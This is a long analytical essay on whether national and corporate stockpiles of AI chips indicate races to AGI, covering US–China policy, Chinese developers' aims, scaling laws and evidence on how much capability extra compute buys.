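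A large stock of chips shows what its owner could attempt. A country that enriches uranium for power stations can later enrich it further for bombs, and its neighbours may worry about this even if the country has no plan to do so. Similarly, Meta could use the chips it had for recommender systems to try to build AGI.

### How rivalry over chips could become rivalry over AGI

Governments plan for what a rival could do as well as for what it seems to want. Much of the case that states will go from competing for chips to competing for AGI rests on this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) begins with economic power, which gives states the same reason to want chips as to want factories. (Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang has since taken charge of Meta's AI models.) If AI agents can do the work of employees, a country can turn money into labour by buying chips, and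 its power will then depend on how many chips it has and how capable its AI is.

The argument becomes about AGI once AI can do AI research. Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues think that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress into a year. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person, which on paper would match a million people. If only one state had such researchers, it might reach superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and so gain a "strategic monopoly". For example, it might be able to locate every rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving those rivals unable to deter it.

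A government that takes the risk of a rival's monopoly seriously can't wait for proof that the rival wants one. The rival's data centres may be meant to serve customers, but they could also run automated researchers, and by the time it is obvious how they are being used, it may be too late to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in this position would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of their own AI rather than fall behind.

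Evidence about either side's current aims can't fully rebut this argument, because two governments that want chips only for factories and hospitals could still frighten each other into attempting AGI. That would happen only if both believed that AGI is feasible fairly soon and that getting it first would be decisive.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This is the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and it is what one would expect from people with those beliefs. The commission defined AGI as AI that at least matches human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". This is far more demanding than Aschenbrenner's definition, which requires only that AI can do the work of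 an AI researcher.

Under the proposal, the government could sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Both measures would speed up the supply of compute, so a single policy would drive both the race for compute and the race for AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

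But the Commission only advises, and the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October 2026, has a much smaller job. According to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, it will coordinate policy and has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Private companies are still the ones building the AI.

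Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project, although their account of the danger helps explain why people want one. Satellites would easily spot a huge desert compound full of AI chips. China would see it as a bid for domination and try to stop it by hacking or, if necessary, attacking the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat of sabotage already exists and could deter any state from an open bid for superintelligence. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. On this view, states might compete fiercely for chips and still not race to AGI, because their rivals would stop them from finishing.

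The standoff works only if states can tell a dangerous AI project from a data centre that runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. They also want inspections inside the data centres, perhaps by AI inspectors that would report whether a site is following the rules without revealing its secrets. These inspections would be unnecessary if the number of chips were a good enough sign of intention.

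Simulations can't settle whether states would behave this way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games in which players took the parts of governments and technology companies. All the players tried to gather compute, researchers and data. The companies usually ended up racing, and they usually sided with their own governments. In many games the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The games are some evidence that actors who want "radically transformative AI" will gather compute. But the game assumes that everyone is seeking such AI, so it can't show whether that is the aim of real companies and states that gather compute.

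### Doubts that a race is under way

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that states are in a race to AGI. They count an actor as racing only if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly because it wants to reach AGI before others. In their view, people who want their country to race usually assume that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be.

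They offer three signs against the last assumption: governments invest relatively little in cutting-edge AI, researchers still move between leading laboratories and between countries, and developers release many frontier models for anyone to download. None of this would be likely in a real race. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), who looked at China's public rhetoric, investment and concentration of resources and found no support for the view that China was racing.

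These signs are fairly convincing about governments but much less so about companies. The American government has little need to pay for a race that private investors are already financing. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their best models for download. Some companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year trying to build AGI before their rivals do, and that is an AGI race by any ordinary standard, even if they have other motives.

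A government's best choice may depend on whether a rival state is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a simple game in which two states each choose to race or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

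The original numbers represent the view of people who favour racing, and they form a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because hurrying makes the race more likely to end in war, misuse or loss of control over AI. They also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage. To get one, it might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, and they could steal its model or sabotage its data centres before it got that far.

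They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back, and still beats it if the rival races. A state that thought its choice had no effect on its rival would have no reason to hold back, and any doubt that the rival would hold back would give it a reason to race. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

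Suppose the rival will race with probability *p* if the state holds back and with probability *q* if the state races. With the revised payoffs, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q*. Holding back is better when *p* is less than two thirds of *q*. If racing is certain to provoke the rival (*q* = 1), the state should hold back if it thinks the rival is less than 67% likely to race anyway. With the original payoffs, that threshold is 33%.

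The exact thresholds mean little because the payoffs are illustrative. But a government that treats a rival's chip purchases as proof that the rival is racing will overestimate *p*, and may then start a race it would have been better off avoiding.

There are signs that Americans do overestimate China's efforts. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who researches Chinese AI, describes a visit to Washington where several people said the United States needed a bigger lead before it could comfortably slow down, but none could say how big. Qian thinks many claims about China's strength mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. People who judge China's strength by counting its chips can easily make the second mistake.

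### What China wants its compute for

China is the most important case for testing whether a state that gathers compute wants AGI. Its government has promised to increase the country's computing power and has explained at length what that power is for.

China's main policy is "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says the plan promotes AI in science, manufacturing, education and health care, alongside a parallel programme for upgrading factories. Chinese companies compete to make models cheap to run, get people to adopt them, and build them into cars, phones and robots. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* finds that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that officials focus on widespread domestic use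 that they can monitor and steer.

China shows how a government can want more compute without making AGI its main goal. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reports that, in guidelines issued in October 2026, the Communist Party and the cabinet promised more computing power, national sites for testing industrial uses of AI, and a faster rollout of smart cars, AI phones and humanoid robots. They also told officials to put the real economy first and threatened to hold them responsible for major losses from "blind investment". A government that believed AGI was close and decisive would be unlikely to discourage its officials from taking expensive risks. But the guidelines also call for breakthroughs in AI theory and state-led mobilisation behind important technologies, so they don't rule out a later push for AGI.

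China's treatment of Nvidia's chips is even harder to reconcile with a sprint to AGI. After the United States allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by the spring of 2026. If Beijing thought the next two years would decide the future, it would presumably have let Chinese developers buy as many as they could. Beijing may want AGI and think it has time to build its own chips first, but then it isn't in the kind of race that many people in Washington fear.

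Some Chinese uses of AI are threatening but have little to do with AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that China deliberately spreads open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it. Graylin, a critic of American policy who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks companies release their models for commercial reasons: Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. The committee and Graylin disagree about whether the state or the companies drive these releases, but both attribute them to motives other than reaching AGI first.

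In its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that the People's Liberation Army was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to a CNBC account relayed in UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. An army can use these chips to analyse intelligence or guide drones, neither of which requires AGI.

### Chinese developers who do want AGI

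Some Chinese companies describe their aims differently from their government. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate on whether China was racing to AGI and collected statements from company leaders. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu said AGI was the ultimate goal of Alibaba, which had just committed about $52 billion over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure. His reason was that wages make up half of the world's output, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry.

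Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, disagreed, saying that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptical case was stronger overall, especially about the government. Official enthusiasm for "AGI" had often produced very little. For example, China's industry ministry made it a funding priority alongside the metaverse, but the projects it described aimed for data centres with just 1,024 GPUs.

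The debaters also disagreed about why China's AI chips were scattered. The sceptic cited an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but Chinese organisations had spread them over many small clusters and left many of them underused. The sceptic took this as evidence that no major investor believed in AGI strongly enough to bring the chips together. The believer replied that export controls were to blame and that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they had the chips.

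Both may be partly right. A shortage can explain why a country has no giant clusters, but it doesn't explain idle chips well. However, many of China's chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, so a million of them would have supported fewer large training runs than a million of Nvidia's best.

The government's language has since changed. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, used it in 2023, an article in the *People's Daily* explained it in this weaker sense. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and treats this separately from general-purpose models. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian takes this as a sign that Beijing now means AGI in the stronger sense. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI,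 and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), who discusses the article in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. *Qiushi*'s warning suggests that some people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, which is a precondition for racing to build it, though the danger it describes is also a reason to avoid a race. On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but the Chinese record of their meeting gives little detail.

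So far, the Chinese government mainly wants AI to spread through the economy, while several Chinese companies and scientists want AGI. These groups control different chips and have different goals for them, so any single answer to what "China" is using its compute for would be misleading.

The record of the Chinese companies fits the view that belief in AGI comes first better than the view that a large stock of chips creates the goal. The export controls of October 2022 don't seem to have lowered their aims. Liang and Yang went on to declare AGI their goal, and Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, after the controls began. Qian argues that the shortage of chips affected how they chose to pursue AGI. Many Chinese scientists now expect it to come from systems that learn by acting in the physical world, through robots and other machines. Factories and data from real-world use matter more on this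 route, and China has plenty of both. The effect of the controls on ambition is hard to isolate, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only weeks after they began and raised ambitions everywhere.

### Large holders with no AGI project

A large stock of compute is not always evidence of an AGI project, because some holders just want to rent it out. CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers, has a large stock because other companies want to use it. A company can also start renting out compute it had used for its own AGI project. When xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the chips stayed in Memphis but became part of Anthropic's attempt to build AGI.

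Observers could also misread why states gather compute. The Chinese government may add compute for factories, hospitals and surveillance, and the army may add it for weapons. From a satellite, all of these data centres could look much like an AGI project.

Concentration in one place helps to separate these cases. The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data, so developers have usually put them close together, whereas a company that answers customers' questions can spread its chips over many sites. ChinaTalk suggested that if the Chinese government or major investors began pooling resources while changing their public statements, their aims might have changed. But a big site can also serve customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect that better methods of training across several sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would make concentration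 weaker evidence.

The share of compute that goes to research is better evidence, because it shows what the holder is doing with its chips. Anthropic spends two thirds of its compute budget on training, research and internal use, which is hard to explain unless the company is trying to build much stronger models. For Meta, an observer would also need to know what the research was about, since improving recommender systems takes research too. Few holders publish the figure. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public, but governments don't have to disclose theirs, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections.

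### AGI projects with few chips

A developer with few chips may still be trying to build AGI. OpenAI was discussing human-level AI when it began in 2015, but Epoch AI estimates that it had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Its stock grew about 17-fold over the next two years, while its goal stayed the same. An observer who waited for OpenAI to have a large stock before concluding that it was trying to build AGI would have been many years late.

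DeepSeek is a more recent example, and some Chinese projects are even easier to miss. In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training. The laboratory claimed that it had discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. MiniMax, which many of its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organisation called such work recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, but Qian points out that American companies would, and that they would regard it as a route to AGI.

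The share of compute a developer gives to research would help reveal these projects, which more careful chip counts and searches for giant clusters would miss. A small developer that uses nearly all its compute for general models is more likely to be attempting AGI than a large one that uses a tenth of its compute for them. Hiring can reveal an attempt even earlier, since a developer needs researchers before it can use a large cluster well. Meta's huge pay offers were a clear sign that its priorities had changed. A government would give a similar sign if it stopped its best AI researchers from going abroad or moved them into a single national project.

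Stated aims are the easiest evidence to find, but they are also easy to misread. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, set out his plan for AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public, when it had good reason to sound ambitious. State laboratories in China have reason to sound less ambitious, and they describe their AGI research as part of AI Plus because that is what the government wants to fund. In the United States, the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name of the Super Intelligence Force is poor evidence that the government wants to build superintelligence.

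Statements deserve more weight when the speaker accepts a disadvantage to act on them. Beijing's preference for Chinese chipmakers is credible because it has left Chinese developers short of Nvidia's chips. The five-year plan promises only to "explore" AGI, but that would look much more like the start of a race if Beijing dropped its restrictions on Nvidia's chips, bought every H200 it could and gathered them in a few large sites.

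## How much capability does more compute buy?

Link 3 of the argument is that more compute makes better AI. A government that bought every H200 it could get would be betting on this. The evidence for it is much better than the evidence about anyone's intentions, because researchers have trained models of many sizes and measured how well they do. More compute nearly always helps, but estimates of the gain from ten times the compute range from one or two points on a well-known test to nearly twenty.

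### The scaling law

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 15% would have a loss of 1.9, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

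Loss falls with training compute along a regular curve, known as a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write it as

*L*(*C*) = *A* · *C*^(−*α*) + *L*₀

*C* is training compute in FLOP, and *L*(*C*) is the loss of the best model a developer can train with it. *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, thousands of words could follow "She opened the door and saw". The rest is called the reducible loss. *A* sets its size, and *α* sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use *A* = 1,070, *α* = 0.155 and *L*₀ = 1.7. These values come from the experiments that led to DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which DeepMind published in 2022.

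Raising compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the reducible loss from about 0.14 to 0.10 and the total loss from 1.84 to 1.80. Every tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, which is a 30% cut. Halving the reducible loss takes almost 90 times the compute. The returns per operation fall quickly, because each tenfold rise takes ten times as many operations as the last one and removes only 70% as much loss.

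An earlier OpenAI study put the exponent at 0.057 instead of 0.155. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that most of the gap came from the OpenAI team's smaller models, narrower count of compute and omission of *L*₀ from its formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) similarly reports that fitting the total loss without *L*₀ gives an exponent of about 0.05 on Chinchilla's own data.

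*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes an explanation for the exponent. In this theory, the loss due to limited training data falls with the cube root of the amount of data, and the loss due to limited model size falls with the cube root of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Compute is roughly proportional to data times parameters, so using ten times as much of both takes 100 times the compute. The reducible loss therefore falls with the sixth root of compute, which gives *α* = 0.167, close to Chinchilla's value. Liu and Gore also argue that developers can keep lowering the loss by training for longer on data they have already used, so running out of new text need not stop progress.

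If Liu and Gore are right, better data and designs lower *A* but leave *α* alone. With an exponent of one sixth, a method that halves *A* has the same effect as using 2^6, or 64, times the compute, whether the developer is small or large. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that much past progress raised the exponent. In that case, better methods help most when a developer has a lot of compute, and a lead in chips becomes more valuable as methods improve. Liu and Gore call their view a hypothesis and tested it on older public models, so the disagreement remains open.

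### From loss to test scores

Customers care about what a model can do, and a 2% fall in total loss doesn't tell them much. Fogelson and colleagues connect the two with a simple model of a test question. Suppose the answer is *T* tokens long and the model must get every token right. Setting aside the unpredictable part of the text, the model gets each token right with probability e^(−*L*), where *L* is now the reducible loss. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is

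accuracy = e^(−*L* × *T*)

If a model answers half of the questions correctly, ten times the compute cuts its reducible loss by 30%, which raises its score to 62%. A hundred times the compute raises the score to 71%, and a thousand times raises it to 79%. Once errors are rare, the error rate is roughly *L* × *T*, so halving the errors requires halving the loss, which takes about 90 times the compute.

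The curve also flattens because scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, but the curve barely rises. Researchers often deal with this by converting scores into log-odds, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), where *y* is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Log-odds have no ceiling, and they rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

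### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used log-odds to test how well compute explains the scores of real models. They gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted this equation:

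log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures better methods that the whole field shares. The developer effect captures any advantage common to all of one company's models, the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The remainder is whatever makes a model better or worse than its compute, release date and developer would predict.

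In this equation, ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so ten times the compute gives it odds of 2.2 to 1, or a score of 69%. Three times the compute adds 0.789 × log₁₀(3) = 0.38, which raises the same model's score to 59%. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to 61 larger models from major developers and got a lower coefficient, 0.467. The table shows what each coefficient implies for a model that starts at 50%.

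| Increase in compute | Score using all 809 models | Score using larger models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 53% | 52% |
| 3 times | 59% | 56% |
| 10 times | 69% | 61% |

The last column is probably the better guide to the frontier, though it is based on few models. Its 61% is close to the scaling law's 62%. Either way, a developer with 1.5 times a rival's compute can expect only a small advantage from it.

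Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. They got the first figure by splitting the scores of individual models into parts. Compute accounted for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the earliest period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the latest. So GPT-4.5 did well mainly because OpenAI trained it with a very large amount of compute. That doesn't mean compute explains 88% of the difference between GPT-4.5 and a rival of similar size.

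The 32% describes differences between models, but it probably understates the importance of compute. Many of the 809 models are modified versions of the same few base models. Mertens and colleagues usually gave each version its base model's compute figure, and compute can't explain differences between versions that share a figure. Among 122 models from major developers, the share rises to 45%.

They also split the improvement from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation would predict for an OpenAI model of its size, which took away 1.3. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

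One reason may be that the study overestimates GPT-4.5's compute. It uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute contributed at most 2.2. If the lower coefficient for larger models also applies, compute contributed about 1.3, or roughly half of the improvement. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these outside estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best late model. Compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared progress, though the published contributions don't add up to the published total.

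Dividing a method's effect by the coefficient on compute converts it into an equivalent increase in compute. The latest period's effect is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, so shared progress made the field's compute 7.5 times as effective in under two years. For the larger models alone, the same calculation gives a factor of about 50. That estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests better methods may have mattered more near the frontier than the main result implies.

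Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from each unit of compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within a single company, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. That difference is enough to raise a score from 50% to 78%, whereas 1.5 times the compute raises it to 53%. When two companies have similar amounts of compute, how efficiently each one's latest model used it can easily matter more than which company has more chips, but compute will usually matter more when one company has a hundred times as much as the other.

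The study has important limits. It relies mainly on one test, though a check on a mathematics test gave similar results, with compute accounting for about three quarters of the top scores. Its data end in March 2025, and it leaves out models trained to reason at length because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for reasoning. When the analysis included ten of these models, compute became less important at the frontier, though it still mattered most. The study also counts only the compute used to train each model, not the compute its developer used to work out how to train it.

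### Compute for experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running its models. Only about 10% of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The three companies spent the rest on testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models they never released.

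The $5 billion is partly a guess. Documents for OpenAI's investors listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending. But final runs would still be a minority of the compute under any plausible correction.

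Companies spend heavily on experiments because a better method multiplies the value of all the compute they use afterwards. Suppose a developer has $1 billion. It can spend it all on one training run, or half on experiments and half on the run. The second plan gives a better result if the experiments make training more than twice as efficient. OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research for every dollar on final runs, so that research would have had to make the runs ten times as efficient to break even on those runs alone. That is a large gain, but the company can also use what it learns in later models.

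So it is hard to separate compute from methods. When Mertens and colleagues credit a company's secret sauce, they may be crediting something the company found by running thousands of experiments on its chips. Anthropic's claim that a lead in compute turns into a lead in methods depends on how many more good methods a developer finds with more chips, which can't be worked out from spending figures. Running more experiments could also bring steeply diminishing returns if researchers run out of good ideas to test, although AI systems that do research might change this.

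The size of the final training run can be a misleading measure of how much compute a lab used to improve a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5, released five months later, scored 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI used more compute in other ways to make this much better model, and its total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

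### Reinforcement learning

One of those ways was reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. The model attempts problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. Generating the attempts uses much of the compute. Models trained this way learn to work through a problem at length before answering, which is why people call them reasoning models.

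The early gains from reasoning training were large and took relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model which DeepSeek built on V3 and released less than a month later, scores 140. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scores 143, five points more than GPT-4.5, which came out later and had far more pre-training. Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training for OpenAI's early reasoning models took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on.

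The low cost of scaling up reinforcement learning can't last. When it takes 1% of a developer's training compute, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total bill, but when it takes half, the same increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. If reinforcement learning also needs a tenfold increase in compute for each equal step in capability, as pre-training does, its gains will become much more expensive once it uses most of the training budget.

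Training models on their own attempts may have a higher ceiling than pre-training. The scaling law describes how well a model predicts human text, and even a perfect predictor would be mostly limited to what people already know. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their argument for diminishing returns may not hold for models trained on their own attempts, since such models can acquire skills that no human has written down. There is some evidence for this from board games. Researchers found that the strength of programs playing Hex and Connect Four kept rising with the logarithm of training compute, and the best programs in games such as chess now play far better than any person.

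### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more compute each time a model answers a question. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and submit the best one. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success and a program can recognise a correct answer, the model succeeds 65% of the time with ten attempts and 90% with 22.

Real tests improve more slowly because their questions differ in difficulty. More attempts soon solve the easy questions and leave the hard ones. Fogelson and colleagues report that the success rate after *k* attempts often follows

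ln(success rate) ≈ *a* · *k*^*b*

where *a* and *b* are both negative. For example, if *a* is −1 and *b* is −0.5, one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, four attempts 61%, sixteen 78% and sixty-four 88%. Each step costs four times as much as the last and gains less. Without a reliable way to check the answers, extra attempts help less still, because the model can't tell which of its attempts is right.

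A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. If a company makes its model reason ten times as long, it needs roughly ten times the chips to serve the same customers. A company with few chips might therefore have a model as good as its rival's but be unable to offer customers the same performance.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents misses part of this capacity, because a model's speed in answering questions is often limited by how fast data arrives from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. An actor with newer chips may have a larger advantage in reasoning than its number of H100-equivalents suggests.

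### Is there a scaling wall?

Since late 2024, some people have argued that more compute is about to stop producing much better models. The argument began with reports that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was disappointing. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes Altman saying that "there is no wall", while Amodei saw no sign of levelling off but warned that "it could stop at any time". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a data analyst at Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

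In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) presents a curve of MMLU-Pro scores against compute that reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%. Each further tenfold increase in compute soon adds only one or two points. He treats 90% as a rough stand-in for AGI and concludes that scale alone won't lead to AGI.

The curve doesn't support that conclusion. Shukla set its position using only two models, and it flattens near 95% partly because the test has a maximum score. His threshold is also far too low. Grok 4's training used about 50 times the compute that his curve requires for 90%, and few people would call Grok 4 AGI. The curve supports only the narrower claim that MMLU-Pro has little room left to measure improvement in frontier models.

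Fogelson and colleagues explain why the choice of measure matters so much. Suppose a task takes many steps, and a model that fails at any one of them fails the whole task. A model that fails at 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. If it fails at 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing a task of 138 steps. Its score on a test of single steps rises by only half a percentage point, but the model can now do tasks twice as long. Someone who wants an assistant to work alone for a day has a very good reason to pay for this improvement, while someone who wants answers to short questions has little reason to.

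The scaling law alone would make this improvement slow. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, or almost three years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has found that this length doubles in much less time. So developers must also be getting large gains from better methods, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

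The 2026 results so far are evidence against a plateau in capabilities. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It went from 143 in December 2024 to 155 a year later and 162 by June 2026. Pre-training also seems to have kept contributing. Tunguz, an investor, relays a claim by Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind that Gemini 3, released in November 2025, improved on its predecessor by as much as any Gemini model had, with "no walls in sight". Vinyals was promoting his own company's model, and he credited better pre-training and post-training, not simply more compute.

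But the steady rise has required compute to grow exponentially. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's stock of compute grew 17-fold, while the best score on the index, which an OpenAI model held at both dates, rose by 29 points. If the extra compute accounted for the whole gain, each tenfold increase would add about 23 points, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Having 1.5 times a rival's compute would then give a lead of 4 points, or three to four months of progress at the recent pace, and having three times as much would give a lead of 11 points, or nine to ten months. The true values are probably lower, because OpenAI also benefited from methods that other people discovered.

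Index points are also an imperfect guide to useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This gives reason to doubt that the index is close to measuring AGI, though the test doesn't show how much more compute would close the gap.

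The limit may be money. Ten times as much compute as OpenAI is paying for in 2026 would cost about $500 billion a year at current prices. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much hardware performance every year, which would cut that to roughly $255 billion after two years. Companies can pay that only if better models keep bringing in much more revenue. Even slightly better models might do so, because customers who always want the best model will switch for a small improvement.

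## Can a developer with less compute catch up or take the lead?

Few companies can afford as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Smaller developers can still try to get more out of each chip than the leaders do.

A developer catches up when it matches a model the leader already has, even months later. It takes the lead only when it builds a model better than everyone else's, so it could match each new frontier model for years without ever leading.

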